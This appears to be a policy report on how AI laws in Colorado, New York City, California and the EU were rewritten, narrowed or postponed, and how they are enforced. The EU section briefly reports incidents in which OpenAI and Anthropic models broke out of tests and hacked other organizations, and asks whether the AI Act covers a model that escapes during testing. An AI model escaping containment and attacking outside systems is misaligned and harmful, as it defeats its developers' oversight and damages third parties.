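The judge's order bars the attorney general from opening investigations as well as from suing. It also covers any law that replaced or amended the 2024 act during the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. The order applies to every violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on a new request from xAI to block the law. Read literally, it protects a company that breaks the law during that period from enforcement even after the period ends.

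Legislators introduced the replacement bill four days after the order. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the lawsuit and industry opposition as reasons for the rewrite, while Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* calls it the product of several years of negotiation between people who wanted more regulation and people who feared that technology companies would avoid the state. Both accounts can be true, because negotiators had been working on a replacement since 2024, and the lawsuit and the June start date gave them a reason to finish.

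In July 2026, after the repeal, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still used Colorado's old law as an example, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

### Colorado's two laws compared

Colorado legislators made these changes after the governor had signed the first act and before it took effect.

| Part | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
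|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None of its own; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Internal checks | Risk-management programs and yearly impact assessments | None |
| What companies must tell the attorney general | Algorithmic discrimination they discover | Nothing routinely |
| Who may sue under the act | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
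| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |
| How a company can avoid a penalty | Defense for those that found and fixed the problem and followed a recognized standard | 60 days to fix the problem, until 2030 |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Some due by 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's attorney general kept his exclusive power to sue and a maximum penalty that ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts at $20,000 per violation. But the replacement law removed most of the duties he could have enforced.

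The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, gives people information and a chance to object. If a Denver landlord uses software to score rental applicants, the software's developer must tell the landlord what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and when not to use it. The landlord must tell applicants that the tool will influence the decision, and a prominent public notice or link is enough.

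If the landlord rejects an applicant, he has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong personal data and request a review by a person. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and must look at the evidence without simply deferring to the score. But the landlord has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the applicant can't demand a correction of the score itself.

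These rights make it easier to use other laws. SB 26-189 leaves people free to sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination act, but without notice that software had scored her, a rejected rental applicant would have little reason to suspect discrimination by an algorithm. Even with the notice, she would have to prove the discrimination herself, without the impact assessment that the landlord would have written under the 2024 act.

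The new act covers seven areas, including health care and insurance, but most hospitals and insurers avoid its main duties in those two areas. Companies subject to the federal health privacy law are exempt except for decisions about jobs, some notices to patients, and extra disclosures when software decides who gets financial assistance. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance count as complying with the act for their insurance business. According to Holland & Knight (2026), these accommodations were absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 act.

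The new law is broad in other areas. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts it with California's rules on automated decisions, which exempt many small businesses and tools that leave a person properly involved in the decision. Colorado's act applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. It also covers software that only assists a human decision-maker, if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

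That last condition could be hard to enforce. An employer might argue that a manager would have rejected a candidate whatever the software recommended. The act helps the attorney general by counting ranking, scoring and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome, and it lets him write presumptions into the rules. Without a presumption he might have to prove what a manager would have done.

### The 60-day cure period

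The attorney general can sue without offering the cure period if he can show the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. If he discovers another violation during a case and the company fixes it within 60 days of written notice, a judge may reduce the penalty.

The act doesn't define "repeatedly", which helps determine whether the attorney general must warn a company before suing. A hiring tool that fails to send one required explanation will probably fail to send hundreds, since software repeats its mistakes. If 500 missing explanations count as repetition, the attorney general can sue without warning over most serious software failures. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked that the rules limit "knowing" and "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected problems and exclude isolated errors. Most companies would then be entitled to a warning.

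Colorado's attorney general must enforce SB 26-189 through the state's Consumer Protection Act, which counts a separate violation for each consumer involved. At up to $20,000 per violation, 500 missing explanations could bring fines of as much as $10 million, ten times New York's maximum for a first violation. New York's law has no similar rule that increases the fine with the number of people affected.

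The cure period will expire on 1 January 2030. An earlier version of the Colorado bill set no end date for it, according to the General Assembly's official summary, so legislators strengthened this provision before their final vote.

The expiry will also end a reporting requirement, which legislators may not have intended. The section that creates the cure period requires the attorney general to report every January, starting in 2028, how many cases he has brought, how many warnings he has issued and how many companies failed to fix the problem. Because the whole section expires, he will have to report these figures only in 2028 and 2029 unless legislators change the law.

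### Colorado changes that made the law tougher

The 2024 act gave companies an affirmative defense that let them win a case even if the state proved a violation. A company could use it if it had found and fixed the problem through its own testing, review or feedback and had followed a recognized risk-management standard. SB 26-189 removes this defense. It adds that complying with the act does not excuse a company from any other law, and that using an automated tool is no defense to a claim of discrimination.

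Until 2030 the cure period is a more generous substitute, because the attorney general identifies the problem in a letter and the company does not have to follow any standard. From 2030 a company will have neither protection, and the law will be harsher on this point than the one it replaced. Business groups will have a strong reason to ask for an extension, and the legislature elected in 2028 will face that decision.

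SB 26-189 also voids contracts that make a software developer pay for a user's discrimination, or the reverse. Large software vendors often ask customers to accept most of the legal risk, and Holland & Knight advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately. In a discrimination case, courts must now divide fault between vendor and customer according to what each did, but a vendor has no liability under this section if the customer used the tool in a way the vendor never intended.

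These changes help people who sue under existing discrimination law more than they help the attorney general. The replacement strengthened some private lawsuits while removing many duties the state could enforce, so the usual description of it as "narrower" is incomplete.

### Where Colorado's rules and the xAI lawsuit stand

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. His department held a public hearing on its revised draft on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups, among others, pressed that day for more time to comply and warned of conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw expected the final rules only shortly before the act takes effect.

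The law's duties begin on 1 January even if the rules are not ready, so a company could have to send explanations before it knows exactly what they must contain. An attorney general would probably be reluctant to sue over a notice whose format his own office had not settled. Weiser's term ends in January 2027, and his successor will then inherit the rules and decide whether to sue.

The court order could matter more than the rules. xAI had until 11 June 2026 to ask the judge to block the replacement law, and enforcement was still suspended as of 8 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). If a request is pending and the judge does not rule by mid-December, the first violations of the new law will fall within the period protected by the order, and companies would have a legal duty from 1 January that nobody could enforce.

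xAI may have a weaker case against the new act. It objected to the 2024 act partly on free-speech grounds, and the replacement no longer requires companies to take care to avoid discriminatory results. But it does require them to explain their decisions, and companies have often challenged compulsory disclosure under the First Amendment. New York's law also consists largely of compulsory disclosure, so a ruling for xAI could encourage a similar lawsuit there.

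### What the two routes share

New York removed its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and Colorado removed its requirement that companies take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The replacement provisions mostly require companies to publish, notify, report and keep records.

This makes violations easier to prove, so people who defend the rewrites as making the laws enforceable have a point. Whether a company sent a notice or filed a report is a simple question of fact, while proving "unreasonable risk" or a lack of "reasonable care" would have required expert witnesses and probably years of appeals. But an attorney general who wins a case under the new laws will usually have proved that a company failed to inform people, and may have no power under those laws to stop the conduct it should have told them about. Legislators in New York and Colorado properly approved these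 changes, but the resulting laws differ in this respect from the ones they first passed.

Both states also left important details to an agency and chose 1 January 2027 as the start date. That is about eighteen months after New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act and more than two and a half years after Polis signed Colorado's first act.

New York and Colorado differ most in how they pay for enforcement. New York created an office and charges the largest developers for its costs. Colorado assumed its law department would need 0.4 of an additional employee and gave it $46,190 for the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, which is less than the total of three maximum fines. The department already has consumer protection lawyers, so the sum understates its capacity, but it now has to write the rules and police landlords, lenders, employers and schools across the state. California's Department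 of Justice said it would need eight people to handle SB 53, which covers only a few companies.

In New York, the first evidence of enforcement will come in January 2027, when outsiders can compare DIGIT's list of registered developers with the companies known to train frontier models. If a large developer is missing and DIGIT does nothing, the law's other duties will look optional too. Later evidence would be a rule that adds reporting duties, or a case the attorney general brings based on a report from DIGIT. If neither has happened by the 2028 annual report, DIGIT will have to explain whether companies had no serious incidents or it failed to hear of them.

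In Colorado the first sign will be the end of the court order. After that, the attorney general's January 2028 report should show how often he issued warnings and how many companies ignored them. A low number of warnings could mean that companies are obeying the law or that 0.4 of an employee is doing little to find violations. The number of complaints he received would help distinguish between these explanations. The act doesn't require him to report it, but legislators could ask him for it at the same hearing.

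## How agency rules narrow a law that has already passed

New York State's new office and Colorado's attorney general had not finished writing their rules by December 2026. New York City and California have finished their rules on software that helps make decisions about people. New York City's rule has been in force since July 2023, long enough for researchers to measure its effects.

Critics of such rules argue that an agency can narrow a law without a vote by legislators. Agencies respond that legislators leave important words undefined, and that nobody can obey or enforce a law until someone defines them. New York City's consumer agency likewise wrote that its rules "generally clarify obligations of employers". Most of them do, but the agency defined one phrase in a way that let employers decide for themselves whether the law applied to them.

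### The phrase "substantially assist"

New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in late 2021, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and applicants cannot sue under it.

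The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had to decide what that meant. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool's score, ranking or recommendation meets the test in only three cases:

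- the employer relies on it alone;
- the employer gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose a bank combines a software score with marks for an interview and for work experience. If the score counts for 40 percent and the others for 30 percent each, the bank needs an audit. If all three count equally, it doesn't, because the score doesn't count for more than either of the others. Most people would still say that software supplying a third of the marks substantially assisted the decision.

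Many employers don't give a software score a percentage weight. A recruiter may glance at the score, read the résumé and form an opinion, and the employer then has to describe how much the score mattered. Two companies can use the same software and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law covers them, and an applicant can't check either conclusion.

Gibson Dunn soon noted in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that the definition "appears to permit" using a tool without an audit when its output falls outside the three cases. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, told employers that if human managers play the predominant role in a decision, they can properly say the city law does not cover them. The firm also described state bills that would close this loophole and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

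### What the department changed, and why

The department made all of these changes through rulemaking after the law passed. It published its first draft in September 2022 and a second that December, held a public hearing on each, and adopted the final rule in April 2023.

| Part of the law | Council's text, 2021 | Department's rule, 2023 | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much a tool must influence a decision | It must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | It must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor or overrule the others | Narrower |
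| Which techniques count | Machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI | Predictions or classifications for which a computer helps choose the inputs and their weights | Narrower |
| Who may audit | An independent auditor | Nobody who helped make or use the tool, or who has a job with or a financial interest in the employer or vendor | Stricter |
| Which groups the audit covers | Sex and race or ethnicity | The same, but auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data | Less checking |
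| When enforcement starts | 1 January 2023 | 5 July 2023 | Later |

The department has good reasons for much of this. The council's word "substantially" implies that some assistance doesn't count, so the department had to draw a line. The impact ratio, the audit's main statistic, can vary widely when a group has only a few members, which is a fair reason for the 2 percent exclusion. The final rule also defined the covered techniques more broadly than the December draft.

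The notice gives less explanation for the wording that mattered most. It says that the December draft modified the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus". That draft, published by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2022), already contained the test of whether a score is "weighted more than any other criterion", and the final rule kept that test. The notice does not estimate how many employers would fall outside it.

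*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) analyzed the 46 comments that the department received on the December draft. Civil society groups frequently asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" criterion because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters asked the department to keep it, and it did. The department could not have granted the civil society groups' request, because it had no power to delete words from the council's statute. But it could have set a lower threshold, such as any score that affects who advances.

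Companies that make hiring software also sought narrower definitions and more exceptions. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law told Groves and colleagues that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Groves and colleagues were not neutral, since some of them had submitted comments on the civil society side, but the vendors' requests are in the public comments.

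The process was formally open, more so than New York State's negotiations over the RAISE Act, but few people took part for a law that could affect anyone applying for a job in the city. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, shows 19 online comments. Labor unions were poorly represented, according to Groves and colleagues, and only a few commenters discussed in detail what the rule would mean for job seekers. Unlike the California legislators who voted on the cuts to SB 53, no elected official had to cast a recorded vote on the definition.

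### How many employers posted audits

Researchers began checking compliance within months. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trained 155 students to act as job seekers and search for the required documents at 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit, or about 5 percent.

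The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. Some companies may also have emailed notices that the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs.

Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the other 95 percent broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may use no hiring software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. They call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the companies that comply but not those that don't. When they and Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs.

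An employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to pay for an audit, post a summary or notify applicants, and applicants who get no notice are unlikely to complain. The department relied mostly on complaints to find violations, so the definition determines both who can be fined and how much evidence the department sees.

### What the published audits contained

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aims but did not think it was an effective way to audit software. One said the definition of a covered tool "creates huge loopholes". Some clients asked whether an audit was worth the money.

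Other problems came from details that the rule left open. One auditor pointed out that a dishonest firm could easily pick the rows of data that made a client look good. Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split. Software vendors often resisted handing over data, partly because the law puts duties on employers but none on vendors. Their resistance is a serious obstacle because *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that an auditor's data and computing power matter more in fairness audits than access to the inside of the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) noted that the law also leaves unclear whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

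Local Law 144 does not require hiring software to pass its bias audit. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives an example of a valid audit in which a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result could post the table and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might lose a lawsuit under other discrimination law.

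This gives employers a reason to keep a bad audit private. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fine for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. That could be because companies mostly published good results or because most of the tools were fair, although auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market fall below 0.8.

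A larger review published a year later, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found more low ratios. It covered every audit the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results differ less than they appear to, because a report often contains dozens of ratios and one low ratio puts the whole audit in the 53 percent.

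Gerchick and colleagues also found many gaps:

- In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing.
- In 86 percent, they could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the rule requires employers to publish.
- Of 25 reports from 2023, they could match only 13 with a report for 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year.
- Some auditors had used invented data, including one set of applicant scores that came from a random number generator.

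If all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. If they had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, 28 percent could. Neither figure shows that a tool discriminated, but an employer can't honestly present such an audit as proof that it didn't, although several made broad claims of that kind.

Two of the paper's six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for stricter auditing. The dataset and code are public, so skeptical readers can recalculate the figures.

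### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review judged the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring software, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings matches DLA Piper's.

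The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office when judging these cases, though it could have done both.

The department's staff had taken those 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits, so they were checking employers that had accepted that the law applied to them. A better review of the same companies would have caught more mistakes, but not an employer that had wrongly declared itself exempt.

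The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violations without them. This weakens its claim about non-compliance, because a department that waits for complaints, and whose helpline loses most of them, would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

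As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions under the law. The Comptroller's staff, who could see the department's files, described enforcement actions as rare.

The department may now be more active. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and its priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

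Levine could demand records showing how much weight an employer actually gives a score, which a student could not learn by searching a website. That would catch employers that misdescribe their hiring, but the rule would still exempt an employer that actually gives the software the same weight as an interview. To cover that employer, the department would have to rewrite its definition or the council would have to amend the law.

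### California's rules on automated decisions

California also settled much of its policy on automated decisions through agencies. In September 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency finished its rules under the state's consumer privacy act. According to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025), they cover "significant" decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. A business must notify people before it collects their data and again when it uses the technology for such a decision. People can opt out and ask for a person to review the result.

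Zweifel-Keegan described an exemption in the California rules for tools that leave a person properly involved. Whether the rules apply therefore depends, as in New York City, on how an employer divides the work between software and staff. A company that can show a person was properly involved owes the applicant no notice under these rules, and she may never learn that software had a part in the decision.

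This kind of exemption gives a company a reason to put a competent person in charge, which may help an applicant more than a notice she doesn't read. But the benefit depends on that person really examining the case, which is hard for outsiders to check because it happens inside the company.

Another California agency, the Civil Rights Council, instead issued rules that prohibit employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, including when a tool has a statistically significant adverse effect on a protected group. The rules took effect in October 2025 and, according to MultiState, also apply to vendors that sell the software. New York City's law neither prohibits such discrimination nor covers vendors. Under the council's rules, employers and vendors can be liable for a tool's effect on applicants, so they gain less by arguing about how much weight its score had.

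The council's rules are a useful corrective to the idea that agencies only ever weaken laws.

### Telling a narrowing from a clarification

A rule that only clarifies a statute should cover roughly the same companies as the statute's ordinary meaning. Testing this in New York City would require a list of the hiring tools that employers were using when the council voted, and the weight each employer gave them. Someone could then count the employers that the statute covers but the rule does not. Wright and colleagues found no reliable figures even on how many employers use such tools.

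An easier test would be to ask the 23 employers that said the law did not apply to them why it didn't. If most use no hiring software, the department's definition did little harm. If most use it and rely on the exemption for scores that don't outweigh other factors, the definition excluded them from the law.

The council's records from 2020 and 2021 could show which tools its members meant to cover. If they discussed résumé-scoring software that recruiters consult alongside other information, the department's definition would be hard to defend as a clarification. The department's internal memos on the December 2022 draft would show who suggested the wording and whether staff knew how many employers it would exempt.

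Legislators can avoid part of the problem by writing the threshold into the law. Colorado's 2026 act sets it at more than a trivial factor, so the state's attorney general has a definition to work from when he writes his rules.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study and a public report on how these tools affect employees. If the researchers ask employers which tools they use and how much weight they give each score, the city will have the figures it lacked when the department wrote its definition.

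## How the European Union kept its fines and postponed its duties

New York City delayed enforcing its hiring law for six months while an agency worked out what the law meant. The European Union kept the large fines in its AI Act but postponed its own rules on hiring software by sixteen months, partly because nobody had finished the technical standards on how companies should comply.

Authorities cannot fine a company for ignoring a duty that has not taken effect, so a postponement weakens enforcement for as long as it lasts. People disagree about whether it also does lasting damage. Defenders of the new dates can say that the duties survived almost intact, while skeptics can point to Colorado, where legislators postponed a law and then repealed it.

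### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides enforcement by type of product. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, through its AI Office. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most other AI systems, including "high-risk" ones used in hiring, lending, education and policing. The act applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline*, 2026).

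Companies that offer general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model could cause large-scale harm, its developer must also assess and reduce the risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

The AI Office can demand information, test models and restrict their sale. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can impose similar fines for breaches of the high-risk rules, and the 2024 text allows fines of up to 7 percent of turnover for banned practices.

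*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission tests models and fines developers. The Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, and can make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity. It chooses any outside experts itself, after considering whether they have recently had contracts with a developer. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation, before it opens formal proceedings. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's findings.

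These powers go well beyond California's. The Commission imposes a fine itself, and the company can then challenge it in the EU's courts, while California's attorney general must first persuade a judge. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2026).

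The act offers less to people harmed by AI. They can complain to the authorities, and consumer groups can bring collective actions, but the act gives individuals no right to damages.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025, after the AI Act had been adopted, the Commission proposed the postponement as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member governments, approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have begun.

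| Part of the act | 2024 text | After the Omnibus | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 | Later |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 | Later |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Four more months for systems already on sale | Later |
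| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must work to ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it | Weaker |
| "Safety components", which can make a product high-risk | Safety function left undefined | Covers only functions meant to prevent or reduce risks | Narrower |
| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Systems built by the same company as the model | Also systems from sister companies and in the largest online platforms | Broader |
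| Sexual images made without consent | No specific ban | Banned | Stronger |

The change to safety components is smaller than it looks. A feature meant only for convenience no longer counts as having a safety function, but the act still covers a component if its failure would endanger people.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the new dates: standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. The 2024 act required member states to name their authorities by August 2025, so national governments caused part of the delay. They then voted in the Council to give companies more time because of it.

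Late standards are still a good reason to delay the duties. A lender that must make its software "accurate" and subject to human oversight needs to know how much accuracy and what kind of oversight inspectors will accept, especially when a wrong guess could bring a fine of 3 percent of turnover. New York responded to a similar complaint about vagueness by deleting its release ban. The EU kept most of its duties and gave itself more time to define them.

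The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Legislators instead fixed the start at those latest dates. Companies can plan around them, and the Commission can't delay the start by declaring the standards unready. But the duties also won't start early if the standards are finished early.

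### How a delay can become a permanent exemption

The strongest reason to call the postponement a weakening is an exemption for products already on sale. If a company has lawfully sold one copy of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same version afterward without meeting them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the first sale as the decisive factor in whether the exemption applies.

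A software company that first sells a résumé-ranking program to a private employer on 1 December 2027 can sell that version to other employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. If it launched the program a day later, it would have to comply from the first sale.

The 2024 act already exempted older systems, and the Omnibus clarified that the exemption covers new copies of them. Postponing the duties by sixteen months also exempts the systems released in that time. A system loses the exemption when its design changes significantly, and many will lose it because software companies update their products often. But a company could keep the exemption by avoiding a significant redesign, even one that would make the system fairer.

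National authorities could measure this effect by counting the high-risk systems that companies launch in the autumn of 2027. If there is a rush, the postponement will have weakened enforcement by more than the sixteen-month delay itself.

### What legislators added

Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has banned AI systems, often called "nudification" apps, that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban covers products designed for the purpose, as well as general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the company has no adequate safeguards. A user who deliberately makes the images also breaks the law, even with a product that is legal to sell.

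The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also strengthened enforcement through its image ban. The ban needed no technical standards, and few companies would publicly defend the products it targets. Its passage is therefore weak evidence that legislators would hold firm on rules for hiring or credit software.

The larger role for the AI Office is harder to classify. It now has sole responsibility for many systems that companies build on their own models, and it has the powers of a national inspector over them. That helps in countries that have been slow to set up an authority. But a national authority worried about one of these systems usually has to ask the AI Office to act, and the office can take up to four months to say whether it will.

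### The liability directive that the Commission withdrew

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the violation caused the harmful output unless the company proved otherwise.

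In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, saying it foresaw no agreement on it. Parliament and the Council had never passed the directive, so the withdrawal removed no existing right. But the AI Act's drafters had left compensation to other laws, and this one was written for cases of fault involving AI.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it could help a patient hurt by faulty diagnostic software but not a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejected. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, much like the rejected rental applicant in Colorado.

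### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Omnibus did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026, the date in the original act. It might need that power. According to The Next Web, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

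The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the questions covered how developers protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores such a request gets a second one and can be fined if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

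OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke out of tests and hacked other organizations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

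After four months, the Commission had sent letters but fined nobody under these powers. That is more than California did about the Hugging Face hack. The Commission can ask whether OpenAI properly assessed the risk of an escape even if nobody was hurt, while California's attorney general would have to show that the company broke its own framework or one of the law's narrower rules.

Staffing and foreign pressure may limit the Commission's enforcement. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate law on digital markets. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to penalize a large American company, but the threat could make it more cautious about doing so again.

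### Whether the act covers a model that escapes a test

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defense. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests.

The Commission can reasonably reply that the act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger if a model was already on sale when it escaped than if the company had never released it.

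The exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the act defines that phrase as a test of a system for its intended purpose. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even if the model hacks a real company.

Timing is also a problem, because both companies had disclosed their first incidents by 31 July, two days before the Commission could impose fines. They could argue that a fine would punish conduct from before the power existed. The Commission could answer that a developer with poor safeguards in July probably still had them in August. Its procedural rules start the five-year limit on fines for a continuing violation only when the violation ends.

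If the lawyers are right about the research exclusion, EU law will have a gap for models in testing, like the one OpenAI asked California to close. The exclusion was already in the act when Parliament and the Council adopted it, so the gap did not come from a later amendment.

### South Korea and Japan

The duties in South Korea's Basic Act on AI took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would impose no fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so the grace period saves companies little money.

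The EU did much the same with general-purpose models, whose developers had duties for a year before they could face fines. That grace period ended on schedule, and the first formal requests went out three weeks later. This is the best evidence that a delay does not have to lead to repeal.

Legislators could have treated high-risk systems the same way, starting the duties in August 2026 and holding back fines until the standards were ready. Fewer products would then have qualified for the exemption, and authorities would have gained some experience before they had to punish anyone. But companies would reasonably have objected to spending money on requirements that nobody had yet explained, and consumer groups might have sued them before any fines began.

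Japan's AI promotion law, passed in May 2025, has no penalties. The government can investigate harm and advise companies, but it relies on their cooperation. Because the law had no fines to cut after it passed, the lack of cuts doesn't show that Japan's enforcement is stronger.

### What would settle the dispute

If the high-risk duties begin on the new dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the Omnibus will have only delayed them, apart from a lasting exemption for older products. A second postponement would make the skeptics' comparison with Colorado much more convincing. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is to have guidance and other support ready in time "to avoid further delays".

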